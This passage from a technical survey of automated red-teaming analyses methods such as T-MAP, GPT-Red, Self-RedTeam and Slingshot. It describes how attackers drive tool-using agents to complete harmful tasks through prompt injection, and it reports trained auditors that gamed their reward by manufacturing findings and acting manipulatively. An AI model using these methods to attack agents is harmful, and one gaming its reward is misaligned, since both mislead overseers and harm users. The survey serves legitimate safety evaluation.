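AEGIS ranks Y first, although X is better. Restoring the standard term would not fix this, because that term assumes the attacker can repeat a failed step indefinitely with the same chance of success. X would then be worth 0.82 and Y 0.84, so Y would still rank first. A correct calculation must record in the state which steps have already failed. Recording them also removes the self-reference, but with ten available steps, one state would become as many as 1,024.

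The tree search corrects part of the error. AEGIS gives a failed branch a value of 0 and then considers the alternatives, so it can still find the second step from X. The initial values mainly affect which route it tries first, but their influence is strong because the search uses an exploration constant of 0.3, well below the usual 1.41, and typically goes only two to four steps deep.

Tung and colleagues evaluated the finished scenarios with a questionnaire for the exercise's participants. They did not compare the search with and without these initial values, so their evaluation does not test the argument for the recursion.

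### An archive of prompts and tool calls

In *T-MAP* (2026), the attacker sends one prompt, and the agent then decides which tools to call and in what order. The method uses no prepared list of attack steps and no known graph. Because the attacker makes only one choice per attempt, this is closer to a bandit problem than to DREAM's chains. The difficulty is that the prompt has to lead the agent through a whole sequence of actions.

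T-MAP explores by keeping an archive, an idea from MAP-Elites, a 2015 search method that stores the best solution of each kind instead of a single overall winner. The archive is a grid of eight types of harm and eight styles of attack. Each of its 64 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination, together with the agent's trajectory, meaning the record of its reasoning, tool calls and their results. A judge gives each trajectory one of four levels:

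- 0 if the agent refused or called no tools
- 1 if its tool calls failed with an error
- 2 if it completed part of the harmful task
- 3 if it completed the task

At each step, the program picks a parent cell at random from those above level 0 and a target cell at random from all 64. A language model identifies what worked in the parent's trajectory and what failed in the target's, then writes a new prompt for the target cell. The new prompt replaces the old one if it reaches a higher level. If the levels are equal, the judge compares the two trajectories and keeps the prompt that came closer to causing the harm.

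The program explores by choosing the target cell without regard to past results, not by adding an exploration bonus. A cell at level 3 therefore gets as many new attempts as one where the agent has always refused. UCB1 would try the more promising options more often, but the aim here is to fill the whole grid. The parent rule exploits past results by reusing ideas from prompts that got past a refusal.

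T-MAP also keeps a table of how often each transition from one tool to another succeeded or failed, and why. A transition counts as a success if that step worked, even if the attack as a whole later failed. The language model receives these counts when it writes a new prompt. The table resembles DARWIN's record of strategy pairs, except that it describes the agent's actions and passes no value back to earlier steps.

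### What the 57.8% measures

The main experiment used an agent based on GPT-5-mini in five environments: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. Each method except the single-prompt baseline had 300 prompts per environment. The table gives averages over the five environments.

| Method | Cells at level 3 | Cells at level 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 1.9% | 87.8% |
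| Repeated independent prompts | 10.0% | 63.1% |
| Refining each cell's own prompt | 15.6% | 50.3% |
| Evolution without trajectories | 32.5% | 23.1% |
| T-MAP | 57.8% | 12.5% |

The 57.8%, which *T-MAP* calls the attack realisation rate, is the share of cells whose best prompt led the agent to complete the harmful task. It is not the chance that a given prompt works, because each cell receives about five new prompts on average and keeps only the best. The rate ranged from 37.5% in the web browser to 84.4% in the file system. T-MAP averaged about 55% over three runs with different random seeds, while evolution without trajectories averaged 22%, so T-MAP's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

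A full grid can still contain much repetition, because the archive keeps two prompts in different styles even if they produce exactly the same tool calls. On average, T-MAP brought 37 of the 64 cells to level 3, but its successful prompts produced only about 22 distinct sequences of tool calls, compared with 13 for evolution without trajectories. Red-teamers who mainly want different tool-call sequences could use those sequences to define the cells.

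Removing the record of tool transitions lowered the realisation rate from 58.4% to 45.7% and raised the share of cells that ended in errors from 11.0% to 20.1%. Removing the comparison of trajectories lowered the realisation rate to 49.8%. Both drops are larger than the usual variation between runs, so it seems to help to learn from what the agent did as well as from whether it refused.

The choice of attacker mattered even more. Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with other attacker models in the code environment lowered the rate from 56.2% to between 18.8% and 32.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was also the judge in the main experiment. It was somewhat stricter than human raters, giving a 2 to about 30% of the trajectories they had rated 3. All tests ran in sandboxes, without the permission checks and user confirmations that many real agents have, so the rates may be lower in practice.

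### Prior knowledge and the cost of a wrong estimate

The three planners need very different amounts of knowledge before they start, and their mistakes have different costs.

| | Needed beforehand | Guide to the next choice | Cost of a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | A library of steps, with their requirements and past scores | Hand-built value | A failed step, or a useful scout that the program never tries |
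| AEGIS | Full access to the network, and each step's requirements, results and confidence | Value passed back from the goal | 10 to 20 minutes per failed step |
| T-MAP | Descriptions of the tools, and lists of harms and styles | Best level in each cell and counts of tool transitions | One of 300 prompts, or a false success that stays in the archive |

AEGIS makes the best use of accurate estimates, but errors in the estimates multiply along a route. If the true chance of success in the three-step example were 0.8 per step instead of 0.9, the route would be worth 0.37, less than the 0.45 for the single step, and AEGIS would wrongly start with the three-step route. A language model assigns the confidences by interpreting a test, so errors of this size are quite possible.

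A wrong score in DREAM affects only its own step. But the scores come from earlier tests and the value function does not revise them for the current target, so the program may keep choosing steps that worked on other models. T-MAP needs no such estimates and can afford many failures, since the main experiments cost between about $4 and $14 per environment. Its most harmful mistake is giving a prompt too high a level, because the prompt then becomes harder to replace and can serve as a parent for other cells.

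A developer testing its own agent is in a similar position to the organisers of a cyber-defence exercise. It knows which tools the agent has and what each call requires and returns, so it could build a graph like AEGIS's and calculate which harmless-looking calls lead towards serious harm. The probabilities would be harder to obtain. T-MAP's counts of successful transitions could supply rough values, but they measure whether a call worked after the agent decided to make it. The planner would also need the probability that the agent makes the call, which depends on the prompt and on everything the agent has read.

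## When the target adapts and the reward can be gamed

Most methods so far assume that the target stays the same while the attacker learns about it, and that the judge's score measures what the tester wants to find. Both assumptions often fail, because developers train their models on the attacks testers discover, and an attacker can learn to raise its score without exposing a real failure.

### How learned values go stale

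When the target changes, the transition probabilities change too, and every value the attacker computed from the old ones is out of date.

Suppose strategy A has succeeded in 30 of 50 tries, and the attacker knows that strategy B succeeds 20% of the time. The developer then trains the target to resist A, and A's true success rate falls to 5%. An attacker that averages all its results will keep preferring A for about 133 more tries, because the old successes keep the average above 20%. An attacker that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result would switch to B after about 13, but its estimates would keep fluctuating even when the target isn't changing.

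Changing one step in a chain can also make the values of earlier steps wrong. In the shop-assistant example, the patient opening was worth 0.36 because the next question succeeded 40% of the time. If the developer cuts that 40% to 5%, the opening is worth only 0.045, less than the 0.10 from asking outright. The assistant still responds to the opening as before, so the attacker can't detect the change until it tries the next question.

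In theory, adding the target's weights to the state would restore the Markov assumption, but no attacker could plan with billions of extra numbers. A more practical approach is to train the attacker against targets that change, so that it learns how to investigate a target as well as which strategies worked on the last one.

### Self-play in GPT-Red

In self-play, a model learns by competing against opponents that learn at the same time, or against copies of itself. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) announced an attacker trained this way, which the company keeps for internal use. GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. The technical paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), *GPT-Red*, describes the training loop:

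1. The program picks a task, such as web research or coding, and a target to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as the body of an e-mail, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the target, reads the result and revises the draft, within a limited number of queries.
4. The attacker submits a final version. The program discards the trial runs and gives a reward of 0 if the attack breaks the rules of the test.
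5. The target continues its task with the final attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The target earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
7. The program uses these rewards to update both models.

The trial runs earn no reward, like the harmless question in the earlier customer-records example. They are useful only because they help the attacker improve its final attack, so training rewards good investigation. The information they provide is always about the current target.

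Wallace and colleagues studied self-play in smaller experiments. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and dipped when the target learned to resist it. In self-play, the target can forget how to resist an old strategy, and the attacker can then return to it, so the two models repeat a cycle. To check for this, they tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the target. Later attackers did better against almost every version of the target, so they seem to have gained lasting skill.

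Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a fixed target. These attackers did well mainly against the target they had trained on and were more likely to rely on a single kind of attack. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

Even in self-play, where the target also learns, attackers with only one target often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding targets with different strengths encouraged the attacker to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In a run against nine targets, the attacks that worked on one often failed on others. But those nine targets were frozen, so the result supports using several targets and provides little evidence about letting them learn. Wallace and colleagues also describe the targets in GPT-Red's final training run as a suite of past models, up to GPT-5.5, so it is unclear how much of GPT-Red's strength comes from training against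 targets that were learning at the same time.

### GPT-Red against people and against GPT-5.6

To compare GPT-Red with human testers, OpenAI recreated scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%.

Part of this gap comes from access to the target. GPT-5.5, instructed to attack but not specially trained for it, roughly matched the human rate when it wrote a single attack without any trial runs. It did much better once it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

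GPT-Red's skill carried over to other systems. On ten data-theft tasks it had not trained on, it kept making progress on the hard ones after GPT-5.5 stalled. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

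OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. How well GPT-5.6 resists prompt injections depends heavily on the choice of test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, placed in the user's own message | 0.05% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Below 4% |
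| Strong attacks, datasets and domains left out of training | From 11% to almost 50% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed, which may be the same measurement as the third row. The Decoder adds that a sizable number would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. The tests in that row left out the safeguards around a deployed product, so the rate may be lower in practice.

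A more serious problem is that GPT-Red had not trained against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could still adapt during the test, but it started with strategies that GPT-5.6 had learned to resist. The low success rate therefore reflects an outdated attacker as well as a stronger target. The human attacks can't separate these two causes, because they were fixed texts written for earlier models. A better test would train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and then measure its success rate again.

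MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that the system is not good at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, or at using images. People still find attacks that it misses. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and images. Most of its practice consists of improving one piece of inserted text over several trials, with the target starting afresh each time. GPT-Red's results are therefore weak evidence about attacks like DialTree's, where each message changes how the target responds to the next.

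### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests self-play on open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In its system, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and target. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the target's refusal, the target answers the rewritten request, and a judge scores the exchange.

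Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the target refuses one of these. Otherwise, the target could win every game by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues model this as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They prove that the target would be safe at a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. They assume that a plain refusal always scores 0 and that unsafe replies score below 0. The target can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If the target scored below 0 on any prompt, the attacker would do better by sending that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

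In this guarantee, "safe" means only that the judge's score is at least 0, so the proof doesn't protect against the judge's mistakes. The guarantee is also limited because exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

Self-play did make the models more robust. On a set of adversarial requests, the ASR on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.2% to 37.2%, compared with 50.5% after similar training on fixed attacks. Against X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns, the ASR on the same model fell only from 76% to 66%. Self-RedTeam trains on one attack message at a time, so, like GPT-Red, it gets little practice with longer conversations.

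### Counting the strategies an attacker really uses

Liu and colleagues also tested whether self-play keeps the attacker's strategies varied. They took about 250 attacks each from the self-play attacker and an attacker trained against a fixed target, then used GPT-4o to assign each attack to one of 35 known strategies.

Simply counting the strategies that appear would be misleading, because a strategy that appears once would count as much as one that appears 200 times. Liu and colleagues use Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the attacks are spread:

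H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

effective number of strategies = 2ᴴ

Here pᵢ is the share of attacks that use strategy i. If an attacker uses four strategies equally often, H is 2 and the effective number is 4. If it uses one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each, H is about 0.24 and the effective number is 1.2.

| | Self-play | Fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common strategy | 29.8% | 86.3% |
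| Entropy H | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Effective number of strategies | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The gap was smaller when the original request was harmless, with entropies of 2.29 and 1.71, or 4.9 and 3.3 effective strategies. The measure also includes failed attacks, so 4.6 is the effective number of strategies the attacker uses, and some of them may rarely work.

The attacker trained against a fixed target also became less faithful to the original requests. Its success rate was still high partly because it replaced some requests with different ones. For example, it kept writing requests about disinformation campaigns when the original request was about something else.

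### Why maximising reward reduces variety

An attacker that maximises its expected reward has no reason to keep a second strategy that works almost as well as the best one. If it uses strategy i with probability pᵢ and that strategy succeeds with probability qᵢ, its expected reward is

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …

This sum is highest when the attacker always uses the strategy with the highest qᵢ. Suppose three strategies succeed 60%, 58% and 55% of the time. Using them equally often gives an average success rate of 57.7%, and using only the best gives 60%. The attacker gains just 2.3 percentage points, but the tester learns nothing more about the other two weaknesses.

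Self-play can counteract this, because the target learns to resist whichever strategy the attacker uses most. Once the best strategy's success rate falls from 60% to 50%, the others are worth using again.

Another solution is to reward novelty directly. Curiosity-driven red-teaming, which Hong and colleagues published in 2024, added bonuses to the judge's score for messages that differed from earlier ones in wording or meaning. In simplified form:

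reward = judge's score + w × novelty

The weight w controls how much novelty counts. Suppose w is 0.5, and novelty runs from 0 for an exact repeat to 1 for something completely new. A familiar attack that succeeds 60% of the time and has a novelty of 0.1 earns 0.65 on average. A less familiar one that succeeds 55% of the time and has a novelty of 0.8 earns 0.95, so the attacker switches. Repeating the new attack shrinks its novelty bonus, which gives the attacker a reason to switch again.

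A novelty bonus can also be gamed. In this example, a completely new message that never succeeds still earns 0.5, and random text is nearly always new. Multiplying the score by the novelty would remove this reward for failure, but would give the attacker no guidance until its first success. If novelty is measured only by wording, an attacker can also earn the bonus by paraphrasing a single strategy. Zymet and colleagues' bandit had no novelty reward, so they had to adjust its exploration setting by hand.

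### Slingshot's short attacks

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker called Slingshot without a novelty reward. Slingshot, a small open model with no tools, talks to a larger model that can use tools such as e-mail and banking, and tries to get the larger model to take an action it would normally refuse. An attack succeeds if the larger model makes the required tool calls or reveals a particular piece of sensitive information, and a program can check for either outcome.

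They trained Slingshot on 70 tasks and tested it on 41 harder ones, with 100 attempts at each:

| | Untrained attacker with instructions to attack | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| Success within ten attempts | 15.0% | 80.4% |
| Attempts that met a refusal | 66.8% | 10.0% |
| Average attempts to first success | 52.3 | 1.3 |

The improvement is large, but the comparison exaggerates it. Nellessen and Kachman chose test tasks on which the untrained model succeeded in no more than 6% of attempts, which guaranteed a low baseline. For each attacker, the last row includes only the tasks it solved at least once, so the two attackers may be compared on different tasks.

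Ten attempts also helped Slingshot less than its 67% success rate would suggest. If it had that chance on every task, it would almost always succeed within ten attempts. It actually succeeded on 80.4% of tasks, which means it solved many easily but kept failing on roughly a fifth.

The attacker converged on short messages that read like instructions, typically about 70 tokens long, although Nellessen and Kachman had expected it to learn complex persuasion. Separate training runs produced variants of the same approach. A version limited to one message reached a peak success rate of 73.1%, close to the 77.4% of a version with up to three turns. In this setting, the attacker had therefore reduced a sequential problem to choosing one good message.

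They conclude that persuasion over several turns is unnecessary here. That holds for the tasks Slingshot solved, but its reward did not encourage exploring other approaches once one worked. A different approach might solve some of the remaining tasks.

A narrow attacker also has few other attacks to try when the target changes. Slingshot's success rate on 11 other models ranged from 0% to 57.8%, and on three of them it did worse than the untrained attacker.

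### Auditors that exploited their reward

An attacker can learn which transcripts the judge scores highly, even though it cannot change the judge. Rosu and Wang (2026) ran into this problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models. They began with two pointwise rewards, which score each investigation separately.

One reward, adapted from Petri, was a score for how concerning the target's behaviour looked. The targets were ordinary production models. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, and its investigations deteriorated into pressing the target for confessions. The score did not distinguish behaviour the auditor discovered from behaviour it provoked.

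For the other reward, Rosu and Wang planted a hidden behaviour in each target's system prompt and graded the auditor pass or fail. This provides a known right answer, but the auditor learned to state conclusions it had not established, probably because a lucky guess scored as well as a careful investigation. It also became aggressive and manipulative.

Rosu and Wang then switched to a pairwise reward, in which the judge compares two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and decides which is better. They found this harder to exploit. One likely reason is that a bias in the judge can cancel out. If the judge gives three extra points for alarming language and both investigations use it, neither gains an advantage, and the quality of the evidence can decide the result. The judge can also compare what the two investigations found, which makes an invented finding easier to spot.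 But if only one of them uses alarming language, the bias can still decide the winner.

Rosu and Wang found that the auditor also needed practice on targets with no planted behaviour to keep false positives low. An auditor that always reports a problem raises no false alarms if every target has a planted behaviour, but it raises a false alarm half the time if half the targets have none. Liu and colleagues similarly used harmless requests to stop their target from refusing everything.

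The best version used pairwise comparison and devoted half of each training batch to avoiding false positives. After three passes through the training data, it scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above the larger model's 13.1, although the reward did not target realism separately. If realism is also scored out of 100, both auditors still produce very unrealistic investigations.

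The trained auditor also did well on targets whose hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning, and with a different set of tools. This is evidence that it had learned more than how to find instructions in a system prompt.

This auditor also converged on one method: controlled experiments in which it changed the framing or scenario and compared the target's responses. This convergence is less worrying than Slingshot's, because one good method of investigation can uncover many different problems. Auditors trained on several families of targets used a wider range of methods.

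### Profit as the reward

If judges are easy to exploit, a tester can try to do without one. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) rewards the attacker with the money it makes in simple two-player economic games. The four games cover bargaining, an auction, a trade and contributions to a shared project. The attacker is a prompted language model. The program searches for better prompts as TAP does, but ranks them by their average profit over several games.

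In the bargaining game, two players divide 100 units, and each pays 30 if they reach a deal. A deal therefore leaves 40 units of profit between them, while walking away gives both players 0. If the attacker makes more than 40, the target must have accepted a loss it could have avoided by walking away.

| Target | Attacker's profit before the search | Attacker's profit after | Target's profit after |
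|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

Before the search, the players split the profit almost equally. Afterwards, all six targets lost money on average. GPT-5.2's figures do not add up to 40, which implies that it walked away from 7 of its 20 games. In the other 13, it lost about 20 units on average.

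Wang and colleagues then asked each target model to summarise its worst mistakes as a short list of rules, which they added to its prompt. All six targets made a profit when they faced the same attacker again. This test has the same weakness as OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, because the attacker was not updated after the target changed. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that most of the improved targets also held up against a new search, but some needed further rounds.

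Profit is a good reward when the rules are explicit and the harm is financial. It cannot measure sycophancy or dangerous advice, because those failures have no agreed monetary value. Even in these games, a higher profit for the attacker does not always mean that the target failed. A rise from 20 to 35 could come from hard bargaining, and only a profit above 40 proves that the target accepted a bad deal.

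Attackers can also game an automatic check. Wallace and colleagues trained attackers on some tasks with rules that a program could check, such as a ban on certain symbols. The attackers often found ambiguous cases in which a reasonable reply would break the rule as the program applied it. The program counted these as successful attacks, even though the target had done nothing that the rule was meant to prevent.

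## Comparing adaptive search with repeated independent tries

An attacker that learns nothing can still reach a high attack success rate if it tries often enough. To measure what adaptation adds, a tester has to know how often the same number of independent tries would have succeeded.

### How success grows with the number of tries

If each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n independent tries succeeds is

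1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that they all fail. At 2% per try, the 150 tries that Zymet and colleagues allowed per behaviour on HarmBench would succeed 95% of the time.

The formula applies to a single goal. Suppose half the goals in a test have a p of 4% and the other half have a p of 0. The average success rate per try is still 2%, but after 150 tries per goal only about 50% of the goals have been achieved, and further tries would add almost none. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries and a breakdown by goal.

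Real goals also differ in difficulty. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) tested an attack that keeps sending random variations of a request, and found that the average success rate rises roughly as a power law in the number of tries. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analyzed the same data and found that, for each request, the chance that every try fails fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average improved much more slowly because a few requests had tiny success rates and kept failing after the easier ones had succeeded.

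Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this spread to forecast large budgets from small ones. They model the success rates of the different goals with a Beta distribution and extrapolate from n tries to N:

ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n tries) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted distribution and is small when many goals have success rates near zero. If an attack achieves 70% of goals within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 88%. If all goals were equally hard, the forecast would be almost 100%. The forecasts for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The ranking of attacks also depended on the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variation did worse than a trained attacker when each had one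 try, but was ahead by the fifteenth try.

Other researchers dispute the shape of the curve. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a crossover from a power law to exponential behaviour. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law and suggests that the crossover could come from the limited size of the datasets. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), all 100 tries failed for many goals, so the researchers added a group of goals with a success rate of exactly zero to the Beta distribution. The model still fitted badly, because nearly every try succeeded for some goals and few did for many others, a split that a single Beta distribution cannot represent. The size of the zero group is also uncertain, since 100 failures cannot distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, 100 tries all fail about 90% of the time, but at least one of 1,000 tries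 succeeds 63% of the time. Forecasts far beyond the tested budget therefore depend on which rate is correct.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that ignored the budget when comparing methods. The study reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it counted its own method as successful if any of 392 replies succeeded, and gave the rival only one reply. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, sampled 50 replies to each with highly random sampling, and got an ASR of 83%. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model, under a different judge. Many of the 160 requests were not really harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so 83% exaggerates how unsafe the model was. Even so, the result seriously weakens any claim that the jailbreaks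 owe their scores to clever design.

### Adaptive Adversaries and targets without memory

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces a benchmark for attackers that learn between tries. In each of its 21 scenarios, the target has a task, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls part of the text the target reads. A program checks whether the output breaks a specific rule. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees its earlier messages, the target's replies and feedback from the check. The target has no memory of earlier rounds.

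Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 battles. The success rate rose with the number of rounds:

| Rounds allowed | Battles won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 9.0% |
| 15 | 11.4% |

The rate for each of the three targets rose from 0–1% after the first round to 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% after the fifteenth. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0%.

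Repeated independent tries could explain the rise from 0.3% in the first round to 11.4% over fifteen rounds. At 0.3% per try, fifteen independent tries would succeed in fewer than 5% of battles, which suggests adaptation, but the first-round figure rests on only three successes. The true rate could be as high as 0.9%, and fifteen independent tries at that rate would succeed in 13% of battles. The first round may also understate how often a single serious try would succeed, because an attacker that expects fifteen rounds may use the first to probe the target.

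A separate control gives much better evidence. On three scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared the usual attacker with one that had no access to earlier rounds, allowing each 15 attempts per battle. The attacker with the history won 13 of 36 battles, and the one without it won none. However, the attacker without the history also couldn't see its own past messages, so it may have sent 15 versions of much the same attack. Testing an attacker that saw its past messages but not the replies would show how much of the gain comes from avoiding repetition and how much from learning about the target.

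Because the target forgets every round, the benchmark isolates the benefit of learning between tries, but it cannot measure the benefit of preparing a target over several turns. Jain and colleagues explored this in another experiment, with 54 battles in each condition:

| Attacker's instructions | Target forgets | Target remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Written for separate sessions | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| Written for one continuous conversation | 3.7% | 14.8% |

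They emphasise the first row, where memory made the target harder to attack. But in that row, when the target had memory, the attacker's instructions wrongly told it to expect separate sessions. With instructions for a continuous conversation, the attacker did better when the target had memory, though the counts are small (8 wins against 2). The low rates in the second row may also reflect poor instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence about conversations in general.

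The benchmark also shows why failure rates should be broken down by scenario: a developer who saw only the overall rates would not know which problem to fix. In a larger follow-up on one scenario, one target failed in 30 of 60 battles and another in 3. On a different scenario, the first target never failed and the second failed 26 times.

### Whether several turns beat several tries

Many papers report that multi-turn attacks work better than single messages. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one. If all goals were equally hard, at least one of five independent tries at 35% would succeed 88% of the time. Goals probably vary in difficulty, which would make the true rate for independent tries lower. Some of the gain may therefore come from adapting, but this comparison cannot establish that.

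*MultiBreak* (2026) also finds an advantage for multi-turn attacks. It allows each method one attempt, but an attempt is one message for the single-turn method and a conversation of two to six turns for the multi-turn method. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by giving single-turn methods roughly as many calls to the target as a five-turn conversation uses. Some of these single-turn methods rewrite their prompts based on each reply, so the design compares conversation with adaptive rewriting and does not include plain resampling.

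Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested how much of the published success of five multi-turn attacks survives stricter conditions. They first ran each attack with its original settings and up to 50 calls to the target, then limited all five to 10 calls and no restarts. They also counted successes only when three judges agreed. The results on GPT-5 were as follows:

| Attack | Original budget and judge | Limited budget | Three judges | Both restrictions |
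|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo moved from last place to second, and the attack that started first fell to third. Requiring three judges to agree probably removes some real successes as well as false ones, so the values in the last column may be too low. Even so, the original ranking mostly reflected budgets and lenient judges.

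The same experiments provide some evidence for adaptation. The two attacks that held up best, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message in response to the conversation so far, while the other three plan their messages in advance. When Zhang and colleagues put other attacks' message writers into Crescendo, its success rate fell substantially. Planning a variety of strategies seemed to matter less. Repeated runs of Crescendo's single strategy, with more randomness in the wording, eventually did about as well as X-Teaming's prepared list. This favours resampling, although each run was still an adaptive conversation.

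Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested how much of a successful conversation the attacker still needs once it has found the right messages. They dropped the earliest messages, sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, and let the target write new replies. On average, about half the messages were enough to reach the original score. In more than half of the successful two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough.

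These figures probably exaggerate how dispensable the early turns are. Wei and colleagues count a shortened conversation as sufficient if its replay reaches the original score. If the last message works 30% of the time alone and 90% of the time after the earlier ones, the earlier ones will still look unnecessary in three replays out of ten. Wei and colleagues also point out that the attacker may have needed the early turns to discover the later messages, which is the benefit that Jain and colleagues measured.

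Shortening the history also helped attacks that had failed. When X-Teaming restarted from its best turn with only the messages needed to reproduce that turn's score, five more turns raised the ASR by 17.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.5 when it kept the full history up to the same turn. But finding the shortest sufficient history takes extra calls to the target, up to ten if the best turn is the fifth, and the comparison apparently doesn't count them toward the budget.

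Overall, the case for learning between tries is stronger than the case for long conversations. A direct test would give one attacker model the same number of calls in three conditions: independent tries, separate sessions with a record of past results, and a single conversation.

### False alarms in a maximum

More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, its errors are independent, and the target never gives a harmful reply. A search that scores 96 nodes, as Jao and Lampinen's beam search does, will then produce at least one false alarm 62% of the time (1 − 0.99⁹⁶). With 150 tries per goal, the target would appear to fail on 78% of goals.

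Graded scores have the same problem. If every reply deserves a score of 0.2 and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 96 scores will average about 0.45. This could partly explain why random selection already beat Petri in Jao and Lampinen's audits.

In practice, the judge's errors are not independent. A judge that misclassifies one reply will often misclassify similar ones, so false alarms are concentrated in fewer searches. An adaptive attacker, however, increases the number of searches with a false alarm, because it follows high scores and so moves towards the kinds of text that the judge misclassifies. The forecasts by Feng and colleagues have the same problem because they treat the attacker, target and judge as one random process and predict how often the judge will report a success.

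### Checking the failures that a search finds

The easiest check is to have a second judge score the flagged replies. If it also has a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, the chance that both judges wrongly flag any of the 96 harmless nodes is about 1%. The tester should then report the second score, because selecting replies by their first score inflates that score. A second reading by the same model removes only random errors, and a different model may share some of the first one's biases. Human review is slower but feasible, because the search leaves only a few transcripts to read.

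Replaying an attack tests whether the failure is repeatable. Jain and colleagues took 62 successful sequences of messages and sent each one three more times to the original target and to two others. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the original target and 12% of the time against the other two. A target that fails 30% of the time has a real weakness, so a failed replay does not prove that the first success was a false alarm. But a search selects attacks partly for their luck, so the original success is a biased estimate of how often an attack works, and replays provide an unbiased one. In a multi-turn attack, the fixed messages may not fit the target's new replies, so a replay can understate what an attacker could do by adapting again.

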